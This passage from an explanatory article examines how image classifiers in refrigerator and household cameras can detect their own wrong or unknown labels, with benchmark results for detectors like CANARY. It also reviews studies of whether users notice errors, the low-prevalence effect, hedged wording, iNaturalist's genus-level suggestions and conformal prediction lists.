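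*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method works less well when the known pictures are very diverse or when the unknown ones differ from them only subtly. Random photographs were not very informative as outliers for finding flaws in manufactured goods. A refrigerator may present both difficulties, because food comes in many forms and a parsnip looks a lot like a carrot. Photographs of unlisted objects taken inside a refrigerator would probably make better outliers than random pictures from the web.

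### Near and far unknowns

Detectors are hard to compare if each team chooses its own unknown pictures. *OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a shared set of tests that separates near unknowns, which are different objects in a similar style of picture, from far unknowns, which also look obviously different in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near unknowns include pictures from CIFAR-100, and the far unknowns include handwritten digits and house numbers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. It also tested whether the software still accepts known objects whose appearance has changed, just as a refrigerator camera should still recognize a carrot in a bag.

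Rajasekaran and colleagues published these AUROC figures in February 2026. The ImageNet results use the collections from the first version of OpenOOD.

| Network trained on | Unknown pictures | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 80.8% | 81.4% |
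| ImageNet | Far | 98.0% | 98.4% |

The near result on ImageNet is a better guide to how well this software would work in a refrigerator camera than the high far result, which came from pictures of textures and handwritten digits. A bandage in the refrigerator is a near unknown by OpenOOD's definition, even though it looks nothing like a vegetable to a person, because the same camera photographs both from the same angle and in the same light, and only the object differs.

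In a product, a detector with an AUROC of 81% would accept about 66% of unknown items if its threshold were set to accept 95% of known ones. This assumes that the scores of known and unknown items follow bell curves of equal width. To accept only 40% of unknown items while still accepting 95% of known ones, the detector would need an AUROC of about 91%.

### CANARY and the classifier's own mistakes

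A refrigerator camera may mistake one listed food for another more often than it mislabels an unlisted one, and detectors designed for unknown objects are often bad at catching these errors. Shin and Kim found that nearest-neighbour distance was no better than chance at separating ViT-B/16's mistakes from its correct answers (AUROC 49%). They designed their own detector, CANARY, to add information missing from the softmax score.

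ViT-B/16's softmax score responds to small changes in only one of the 768 directions in which its features can vary. If there were only two features, orangeness and taper, the top score could be drawn as height on a map with one feature on each axis. At almost any point, one direction would lead most steeply uphill, and a small step at right angles to it would leave the height unchanged. With 768 features, there is still only one steepest direction. That direction varies from picture to picture, and a large step at right angles to it can change the score, so no particular feature is permanently irrelevant to the score.

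Shin and Kim compared many ways of measuring distance and found that most of the useful information they provided was already in the softmax score. For example, comparing a picture only with others of the same label, instead of with all training pictures, raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the softmax score.

CANARY therefore removes the duplicated part before it measures anything. It works in four steps.

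1. The software takes the training pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and finds the 512 directions in which their features vary most. It removes these directions from every picture's features. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 numbers, called the residual.
2. If the classifier labels a new picture "carrot", the software compares its residual with those of the stored carrots and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
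3. It turns this distance into a value between 0 and 1, the share of correctly labelled validation pictures that had a larger distance. It converts the softmax score in a similar way, to the share of those pictures that scored no higher.
4. It combines the two values as w × ln(softmax value) + (1 − w) × ln(residual value). The maker chooses the weight w by testing the detector on ordinary validation pictures.

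If a label has a softmax value of 0.5, which is typical of correct labels, but a residual value of only 0.02, a weight of 0.8 on the softmax value gives a result of −1.34. The result would be −0.69 if the residual value were also 0.5. The low residual value therefore has the same effect as lowering the softmax value to 0.22 while keeping the residual value at 0.5. With a weight of 0.95, the effect is the same as lowering the softmax value only to 0.42. Shin and Kim's best weights ranged from 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 for ViT-B/16, so the softmax score usually has the greater influence on the result.

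The tests of CANARY covered five networks under 77 conditions each, for 385 tests in total. Of the 77 conditions, 75 were ImageNet pictures with artificial damage such as blur, noise or simulated weather at five levels of severity. The other two were a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel and a collection of artistic versions of objects. The main measure was how many errors remain among the accepted labels as the software accepts fewer, compared with a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of the 385 tests. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.02 percentage points.

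The gains were as small as the losses for some networks. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 conditions and then the results on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects photographed at unusual angles.

| Network | Softmax, 77 conditions | CANARY, 77 conditions | Softmax, ObjectNet | CANARY, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 82.17% | 82.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89% | 84.01% | 81.04% | 81.21% |
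| Swin-B | 82.98% | 83.77% | 79.41% | 80.86% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 81.81% | 82.58% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 80.23% | 81.97% |

Even with EfficientNet-B4, which had the largest average gain over the 77 conditions, the detector ranks a right answer above a wrong one only about 84 times in 100 instead of 83. Of these tests, ObjectNet is the closest to household camera use. CANARY never did worse than the softmax score there, but on four of the five networks at least one other detector had a higher AUROC. CANARY's main advantage is reliability. Another detector, RMDS, beat it on ObjectNet with two of the networks, but RMDS's AUROC with ViT-B/16 averaged only 50% over the 77 conditions.

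Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps most where the softmax score is weakest, so a maker can estimate the benefit from a test on ordinary pictures. Checking one picture takes only about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card. The stored residuals for ImageNet's 1,000 labels take up about 0.6 gigabytes, but with 37 foods and a similar number of pictures per label, they would take up about 22 megabytes, which seems manageable for an appliance.

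Shin and Kim designed CANARY to rank the classifier's right and wrong answers, not to flag unknown objects. It might flag a bandage if the residual looked unlike that of the vegetable the classifier chose, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that it can't catch a picture that is truly typical of the wrong label. A tub of soya dessert that looks exactly like yoghurt from above would probably be such a case.

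### Checking whether the label survives small changes

Software can also alter the picture slightly and check whether the label stays the same. A "carrot" label seems less trustworthy if it turns into "tomato" after a small rotation. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, noise and image compression.

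For ordinary mistakes on clean pictures, this check did worse than the softmax score in every family of models. With one group of older networks, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, although it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. If the logit for carrot is 3 higher than the logit for tomato, the label can change to tomato only if the alteration shifts the two logits by at least 3 in total. Labels with a narrow lead are therefore the most likely to flip, and the softmax score already identifies those. A confident error such as the bandage probably has a large lead and would keep the same label after a slight change in brightness.

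The check did add information when something had distorted the scores themselves, such as certain kinds of image noise or an attacker's changes to a picture to fool the network. The benefit under noise did not extend to other kinds of image damage. The check might be worthwhile for a night camera because dark pictures can be noisy, but the study did not test one.

### Judging both jobs together

A product has to catch both its own mistakes and unknown objects. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a mix of pictures of known and unknown objects, using two scores with separate thresholds. The software accepts a label only if one score suggests that the object is known and the other suggests that the label is right.

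They summarised each system with F1, which combines the share of accepted labels that are right with the share of all known items that the software accepts with the right label. F1 is twice the product of the two shares divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

| Network and unknown pictures | F1, softmax score alone | Best F1 with a second score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4% | 67.7% |
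| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, far | 79.1% | 79.6% |

The second score helped a little with far unknowns and hardly at all with near ones. The table also makes the two-score system look better than it is. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test pictures, and they allowed a threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so adding a second score could never lower the result.

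A maker has to set the thresholds before knowing what people will put in front of the camera. Li and colleagues simulated this by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unknown pictures and then testing with handwritten digits. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for the individual scores. Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test would have given 31.9%, so the thresholds did not transfer well from one kind of unknown object to another.

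Better training helped more than adding a second detector did. Li and colleagues' training method, SURE+, blends and distorts the training pictures and averages the network's weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the softmax score alone, it raised F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% for near unknowns and from 57.0% to 61.4% for far ones. A maker with limited time might therefore do better to improve the classifier before adding a detector.

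### What each detector needs

A company that builds its own classifier can use any of these methods, but one that sends pictures to another firm's model may get back only a name or a sentence.

| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Top softmax score | The top score |
| Temperature scaling | The logits or the full set of scores |
| Energy | The logits |
| Nearest neighbour | The features, plus stored features of training pictures |
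| COMBOOD | The features and values from earlier layers, for new and training pictures |
| Outlier exposure | The ability to retrain the network |
| CANARY | The features and top score, plus stored features of training pictures |
| Small changes to the picture | The label for each altered copy, and preferably its score |

Temperature scaling needs only the full set of softmax scores, because they preserve the differences between logits. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes, so it can't be computed from those scores alone.

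The software inside Samsung's refrigerators could therefore use any of these detectors, but the part that relies on Gemini may not be able to, because cloud services don't normally give customers access to a model's internal features. Samsung could still send several altered copies of a picture and compare the answers, but this would cost several times as much. Google runs the model behind its Nest cameras and presumably has access to the model's internal features. However, these detectors were mostly designed for models that make a single choice from a fixed list, and writing a sentence about a raccoon knocking over a bin involves many choices in a row.

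No appliance maker appears to have reported using any of these detectors in a product. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* has two co-authors who work at Samsung's AI research centre in Cambridge, so people in the company know these methods, but that isn't evidence that its refrigerators use them.

### Two hundred items in a kitchen

Suppose a household puts away 200 items, and the classifier has no correct label for four of them. Its detector accepts 95% of known items and 40% of unknown ones, which would be a good result for near unknowns. The refrigerator prompts the owner about every item the detector rejects.

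The detector rejects 5% of the 196 known items, or about 10, and 60% of the four unknown items, or 2.4 on average. The owner therefore gets about 12 questions, only two or three of them about unknown items. One or two unknown items still end up on the list under a wrong name.

Changing the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector gives these results.

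| Known items accepted | Questions about known items | Unknown items caught | Total questions | Share about unknown items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.3 of 4 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 95% | 9.8 | 2.4 of 4 | 12.2 | 20% |
| 80% | 39.2 | 3.4 of 4 | 42.6 | 8% |

Most of the questions concern known items because there are 49 times as many of them. If 40 of the 200 items were unknown, the 95% threshold would produce 32 questions, 24 of them about unknown items. The detector would then be more useful, although the other 16 unknown items would still get a wrong name. An ordinary week's shopping may well include 40 unknown items if the classifier has labels for only 37 fresh foods.

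Some of the ten questions about known items may still be useful, because those items may have the wrong label. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 of the 196 known items. A detector that rejects known items regardless of whether their labels are right would catch only about one in 20 of these mistakes, so nearly all ten questions would be about correct labels. If the detector is also good at picking out mislabeled items, so that half of the ten questions concern wrong labels, then seven or eight of the 12 questions are worth asking.

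## Studies of whether people notice wrong labels

Even a good detector misses some wrong labels, and then only the user can catch them. This is difficult when the wrong name is plausible, the object is out of sight, errors are so rare that people stop looking for them, or checking a label takes more effort than the right answer is worth.

Most of the research is on blind people and people with low vision, who use phone apps to identify groceries and read packaging, and often can't check the answer by looking. Sighted people can't check by looking either when they read their refrigerator's food list in a supermarket.

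### Fifteen groceries and a phone

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 blind and low-vision people to look for recognition errors at home. Each received 15 products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water and two kinds of coffee. They photographed one product at a time with the URCam app and listened to the name it gave. Then they told the researchers whether they thought the name was right and how sure they were. After all 15, they repeated the task in a different order.

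URCam used InceptionV3, an image network that the researchers had trained further on 3,375 photographs that blind people took of these products. The app responded "Don't know" if the top score was below 0.4 or the scores were spread too evenly over the labels. Otherwise, it read out the label in the same way whatever the score, so a label with a score of 0.5 sounded just like one with 0.99.

After a "Don't know" result, participants took another picture. In 119 of 216 cases they turned the product to show a different side. Less often, they moved the camera around it (29 cases) or moved the product somewhere else (23). These strategies were sensible because the angle matters a lot to a classifier, and none of the participants claimed any expertise in machine learning. Unlike a "Don't know", a wrong name gave them no cue to try again.

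The app was right 76% of the time. The table shows the average number of trials per participant.

| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Name was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Participants caught 49% of the errors on average. The difference between their first attempt (51%) and their second (46%) was not significant, although they decided faster the second time. About one in seven of the names they accepted was wrong, compared with about one in four of all the names they heard. They were nearly as confident when they accepted a wrong name (certain or very certain 84% of the time) as when they accepted a right one (90%).

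Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Some errors were easy to notice, such as confusing chicken broth with diced tomatoes, because the broth feels more liquid. But cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke have the same shape and weight. One participant realised the app had made a mistake only when it called both LaCroix cans apricot.

People would probably catch fewer errors in daily life, since these participants knew they were supposed to look for errors and had heard a list of the 15 products beforehand. But the researchers had included products that are hard to tell apart, and an ordinary cupboard might contain fewer of those. "About half" is a rough figure because the study had only 12 participants and their results varied widely.

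The researchers also asked about the apps that participants already used, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI. Participants never checked the results in nine of the 20 combinations of person and app. One participant would believe the app if it identified a $5 bill. Another knew that Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong but didn't consider this "wrong enough to call it wrong".

### Wrong captions that people explained away

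People can accept a strange description by inventing a reason for it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic captions, after warning them that some would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a low-confidence warning. One participant made sense of the caption by deciding that the skateboarder must be an older man. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she would probably have shared this one.

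The researchers then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Stressing error reduced trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale when the caption didn't fit its tweet, and didn't change trust when it did. Percentages and verbal descriptions of confidence worked equally well.

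A designer would want this pattern, though the effect is small. Some of the paired wordings also differed in strength. For captions with very low scores, one group read "I'm only sort of confident" and the other read "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", which most readers would take as less confident. No wording could make up for a badly wrong score. The software gave "horse" a 98% score for a picture of an alligator on a golf course, so even the cautious version put the chance of error at only 2%.

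People don't even need a story to explain a plausible grocery name, such as the one the refrigerator gave the imitation cream cheese after reading only part of the product's name.

### Two weeks with a vision-language assistant

Newer software describes pictures much better, but its remaining errors can be subtle. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used GPT-4o. The participants used it for two weeks in late 2024, about two-thirds of the time in their own or other people's homes. The app described each photograph in a sentence, and users could then ask questions about it.

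About 92% of the opening descriptions contained no made-up details. But 22% of the answers to users' questions were partly or completely wrong, rising to 35% for questions about text and graphics. The app misread cooking times and medicine doses in ways that didn't sound odd, for example giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

Users rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, and only 26 of 446 ratings were a 1 or a 2. These low ratings typically came from people who had found an error straight away by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One user asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app answered that none was visible, but a friend who was there could see the mould. Without the friend, the user might have missed the error and given the answer an ordinary rating.

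People notice whether an app is good overall, but that doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. In an earlier diary study by the same group, older software gave fully accurate descriptions only 32% of the time. Its users rated their satisfaction 2.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for the newer app.

According to *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind people check for errors by trying apps in situations where a mistake would do little harm, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing the results with those of other apps. Most of these checks take time. In the diary study, when the information wasn't critical, many participants avoided asking the app even a second question because it seemed too slow or awkward in public.

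*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents software that makes one of these checks quicker. It has three models describe the same picture three times each, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the software as with a single description. All but one preferred seeing the variations.

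The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Three models trained on similar pictures might all label a tub of soya dessert "yoghurt", and their agreement would make the wrong label more convincing.

### Why people miss rare things

Sighted people can also miss things in plain view, especially things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results, and the last column is derived from them.

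| Pictures with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes a common explanation that people need stronger evidence before they report a rare target and also stop searching sooner. Another suggestion is that they press the "nothing there" button out of habit. In some experiments people corrected such slips when they had the chance, but in others, with realistic X-ray pictures of luggage, the effect persisted.

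Training and high stakes don't remove the effect either. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cancer cases to the normal work of a breast-screening practice. Even with these cases, only about 1% of patients had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When the same cases were shown in a session where cancer was common, radiologists missed 12%.

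Scanning a long food list for mistakes is a similar task. If the first 50 entries are right, people will probably read the next 50 less carefully. But people in the experiments knew what they were looking for, and it was visible in the picture. An owner cannot tell from the word "yoghurt" alone that it is wrong, and has to remember buying soya dessert or look at the photograph next to the entry. Owners also usually read the list to find out whether they have milk, rather than to find errors. Both differences suggest that owners would miss more than the people in the laboratory did. However, a list is much tidier than a pile of overlapping photographs, and owners know roughly what they bought, which may make errors easier to spot.

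The laboratory percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for a refrigerator camera. People can also miss errors when errors are common. In Hong and Kacorri's study, almost a quarter of the names were wrong, and participants missed half of the wrong ones.

People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but they missed fewer in total, as the last column of the table shows, so the effect isn't a reason to prefer a less accurate product. The problem is more serious for a product that relies on its users to catch the last few errors, such as a camera whose owner has already dismissed hundreds of correct alerts.

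### When expressions of doubt help

A product can flag the labels worth checking, and how certain an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people used AI answers to medical questions. Answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate themselves, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

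Other features of an answer affect trust without helping people judge it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long descriptions from security cameras might have the same effect, although the experiment didn't involve cameras. Showing uncertainty in more detail may not help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw the uncertainty of individual tokens agreed with the AI more often than people who didn't, though both groups were about equally confident in its answers.

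Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested warnings about objects that people couldn't see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The person could see the finished pattern but not the pieces the AI had picked. After each move, participants chose whether to accept it or step in, for example by asking the AI to check. Only 36% of the moves were right.

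| What participants received | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

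Participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones when they had only the original message. An exact description helped them reject wrong moves, and they still accepted almost as many right ones. A refrigerator label such as "white tub, red lid, possibly yoghurt" might help in a similar way, because the owner can compare the details with what they remember buying.

Marking wrong moves as doubtful helped even more, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide which moves to mark, and no product has those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, participants accepted far fewer correct moves. The uncertainty was a poor guide to errors. In a related test, adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the model's reported uncertainty. A household camera could have the same problem with two yoghurts in nearly identical tubs.

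Suppose these acceptance rates applied to a refrigerator that labels 100 items and gets 95 right. Without warnings, the owner would accept about 75 correct labels and four wrong ones. With warnings based on the model's own uncertainty, the owner would accept about 57 correct labels and two or three wrong ones. The warnings would keep the owner from accepting one or two wrong labels, but would also lead the owner to reject about 18 more correct ones. The real rates would surely differ, because most of the puzzle moves were wrong and participants' choices had no consequences.

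### What has been studied in homes

No published experiment seems to have measured how often owners of smart refrigerators or security cameras notice wrong labels. The evidence from homes comes from two studies of blind and low-vision people using phone apps built for research.

| Obstacle | Evidence from phone apps at home | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The name is plausible | Hong and Kacorri's similar groceries; wrong doses and cooking times in the diary study | MacLeod and colleagues' captions |
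| The object is out of sight | Both home studies, for users who couldn't look | Poelitz and colleagues' hidden puzzle pieces |
| Errors are rare | None | Wolfe and colleagues' search task; breast screening |
| Checking costs too much | Users who skipped checks or further questions | Experiments on the effort of judging AI advice |

There is at most anecdotal evidence that any of the four obstacles affects sighted appliance owners, so all four are inferences. The safest is probably that plausible errors are hard to notice, because people have little reason to doubt a believable name. The least certain is that errors are rare, because manufacturers don't publish error rates.

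Whether a label is worth checking depends on what the owner uses it for. If a check takes five seconds and one label in 20 is wrong, the owner spends an average of 100 seconds checking for each error found. If a typical error wastes only a minute, it makes sense not to check. For someone with a milk allergy, catching a single error could justify all the checking. Products can force people to think before they accept an answer, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that this may reduce overreliance, but it also takes more effort.

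### Absurd errors are easier to spot

As the refrigerator anecdotes suggested, the errors people report may be quite unlike the ones they miss. Chen and colleagues describe blind users who recognised a mistake when a description of a kitchen included an accordion, because it didn't belong there. An out-of-place detail doesn't always reveal an error, as the skateboarder example shows, but the people who read that caption knew little about the photograph. Someone who has just put away the shopping knows what they bought, so they can rule out an avocado the size of their husband's head.

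An absurd error is also more fun to share. In an invented example, cameras make 10,000 errors, of which 500 are absurd and 9,500 are plausible. Owners notice 90% of the absurd errors and post one in ten of those online, which makes 45 posts. They notice 20% of the plausible errors and post one in 100 of those, which makes 19. About 70% of the posts are then about absurd errors, although these make up only 5% of all errors. A maker that used owners' posts to decide what to fix could easily focus on absurd errors and leave thousands of plausible ones uncorrected.

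## Ways of letting users correct or limit a label

An owner who notices that the refrigerator has listed soya dessert as yoghurt can rename the entry, but the next tub may well get the same wrong name. Designers have also tried giving a broader name when confidence is low, offering a short list of candidates, letting users train the product to recognise their own objects, and withdrawing labels that have caused harm.

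In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for products that use AI, three of which apply directly to wrong labels. A product should make mistakes easy to correct, ask the user or do less when it is in doubt, and tell users how their actions will affect what it does later.

### A genus instead of a species

iNaturalist is an app and website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals. As Scientific American explains, its software suggests names for each photograph. The user accepts one or chooses a broader category such as "Plants", and other members then discuss the identification until they agree.

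The software can also suggest a broader group itself. iNaturalist staff describe rolling scores up the tree of life to find a group with a higher combined score. If two moth species in the same genus score 0.55 and 0.40, the genus scores 0.95, so the genus can be fairly certain even when the species is doubtful.

In *Identification Tool Suggestions* (2017), an online discussion, iNaturalist co-director Scott Loarie reported early results from a test on 50,000 photographs. The top species suggestion was right 57% of the time. The software recommended a broader group for 77% of photographs, and 93% of those recommendations were right. So it recommended a correct group for about 72% of all photographs, a wrong one for about 5%, and none for the rest.

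Broader answers are safer but less useful, and "living thing" would always be right. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, worked out how to choose the level. They measured an answer's usefulness by how many possibilities it rules out:

information = log₂(labels on the whole list) − log₂(labels still possible after the answer)

If the list has four moth species, naming the species gives log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of information. Naming a genus that contains two of them gives 1 bit, and naming only "moth" gives none.

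The program is designed to give as much correct information as possible while keeping the share of right answers at a chosen level, such as 90%. For each possible answer, it adds a number λ to the amount of information in the answer, multiplies the sum by the probability that the answer is right, and then gives the answer with the highest result. The table shows this calculation for the two moths that scored 0.55 and 0.40.

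| λ | Species (2 bits, probability 0.55) | Genus (1 bit, probability 0.95) | "Moth" (0 bits, probability 1) | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 | Species |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.00 | Genus |
| 20 | 12.10 | 19.95 | 20.00 | "Moth" |

A larger λ gives more weight to being right and less to being specific. The program tests different values of λ on labelled pictures until the share of right answers reaches the target.

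An ordinary classifier of that period, choosing among 1,000 ImageNet labels, was right for 41.5% of the pictures. Deng and colleagues' program, set to be right 90% of the time, gave a specific label for 28% of the pictures, a broader one for 55%, and "entity", which is too broad to be of any use, for the remaining 17%. Classifiers are far more accurate now and would need to use broad labels less often, but the method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

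Using a broader label can also help with objects outside the label set. The researchers removed five labels, including "German shepherd" and "ambulance", then tested their program on pictures of those things. It often chose a correct broader group, though the accuracy target covered only the remaining labels and so did not apply to these pictures. A refrigerator could similarly label a parsnip a "root vegetable". It would still have no correct label for a bandage, because the broadest label in a tree of foods is "food".

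### Two moths that look the same

Choosing the right level depends on having reasonable probabilities. *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species*, a 2026 discussion on iNaturalist's forum, describes a case where the computer vision (CV) software's probabilities are not reasonable. Adult banded tussock moths and sycamore tussock moths look the same in photographs, so the best answer is their genus, *Halysidota*. A forum member found that the software always named the banded species, with more than 99% certainty. At a probability of 0.99, the formula above would choose the species even with λ at 20.

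Another member offered an explanation. The caterpillars of the two species are easy to tell apart, so both species have enough photographs to be on the label list. People can also identify adults in the far north, where only the banded species lives, but there is no area where only the sycamore species lives. The training set therefore contains many banded adults and very few sycamore ones, even if every label is correct.

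High confidence is still informative in general. *Image recognition in iRecord*, the Biological Records Centre's 2026 evaluation of a British site for wildlife records, reports that labels with higher scores were more likely to be right. A confidence threshold, however, can't catch the mislabeled moths. Forum members quote iNaturalist's plan to suggest a family or genus more often when confidence in the species is low, but one of them points out that confidence in the moth labels is high.

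The member who found the problem began changing local records back to the genus, but it isn't clear that this will train the software to stop there. According to a member in *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*, the software ignores photographs identified only to genus if any species in that genus has enough pictures to be on the list. Changing a record to the genus would then only remove a bad example. Another member reports that patient corrections did improve the suggestions for some Californian plants. In one of those cases, experts also supplied the correct genus and species names, which gave the software better labels to suggest.

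Users also add new errors while volunteers correct old ones. Someone accepts a wrong suggestion without checking, someone else agrees, and the photograph can become training data for the next model. iNaturalist updates its model every month or two, according to *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), so a correction could take effect fairly soon. But in *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works*, a member describes correcting labels on the pupae of one moth species for several years without stopping the error.

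Some members want the app to hide species suggestions unless the user asks for them, but this could also make more work for volunteers. Under the rule that Loarie described in 2017, more than two-thirds of the people who identify a photograph must agree. If the user accepts a correct species suggestion, one more person has to confirm it. If the suggestion is wrong, three people have to outvote it. If the user starts with the genus, two people have to supply the species, assuming that the genus doesn't count as a vote against them. When a share w of the species suggestions is wrong, starting with the species takes an average of 1 + 2w more people, which is fewer than two if less than half of the suggestions are wrong. Hiding the suggestions would therefore save volunteers work on moths like these but add work on familiar birds.

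At least one household camera now has a similar feature. Birdfy (2026), which sells bird feeders with cameras, announced that its vision-language model gives a broader category when a picture is too blurry to show the species. This would suit a dim or distant bird, but two species can also look identical in a sharp picture.

### A short list that usually contains the right name

A product can show several candidate labels and let the user choose. The right number depends on the picture, since three labels are too many for an obvious carrot and may be too few for an unclear one. Conformal prediction varies the length of the list for each picture so that the list contains the right label at a rate the maker chooses.

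Suppose the maker of the four-label vegetable classifier wants the listed labels to include the correct one 90% of the time, and has nine labelled test photographs. The classifier gives the correct labels scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.20. The lowest is 0.20, so the product will list every label that scores at least 0.20.

| New photograph | Scores | List shown |
|---|---|---|
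| Clear carrot | Carrot 0.91, others 0.05 or less | Carrot |
| Small red pepper | Tomato 0.55, pepper 0.45 | Tomato, pepper |
| Very unclear picture | 0.29, 0.26, 0.24, 0.21 | All four |

If the new photograph is of the same kind as the nine test photographs, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. The list omits the correct label only when that score is the lowest, which happens one time in ten, so the list includes the correct label 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, although a poor classifier will produce long lists.

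For a larger test set, the maker subtracts each correct label's score from 1 and sorts the results from smallest to largest. With n photographs and a permitted error rate of α, the limit is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 1,000 photographs and an error rate of 10%, the limit is the 901st result.

The rate is an average over all pictures, so the list might contain the right name 99% of the time for carrots and much less often for peppers. Like calibration, the rate measured on clean test photographs may not hold in a real refrigerator.

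The guarantee fails for objects outside the label set. A list drawn from "carrot", "tomato", "pepper" and "apple" can never contain "mango". If 40 of a household's 200 items have no correct label, and the lists for the other 160 include the right name 90% of the time, only 72% of all the lists contain the right name. A mango that scores 0.91 as a carrot gets a list with one entry, so the owner doesn't see a long list that might have raised suspicion.

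*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such lists help people. In one of its three tasks, 150 participants saw pictures from ObjectNet for 0.22 seconds each and chose from 20 names. A third got no help, a third saw the software's top three names, and a third saw a conformal list, averaging 1.68 names. Both kinds of list contained the right name about 94% or 95% of the time.

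People given conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people given the top three names or no help. The top three names did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. Conformal lists were most useful when they contained a single name, which means much of their advantage came from helping people recognize when they could trust the software. Participants did usually trust it, choosing a name from the list 95% of the time.

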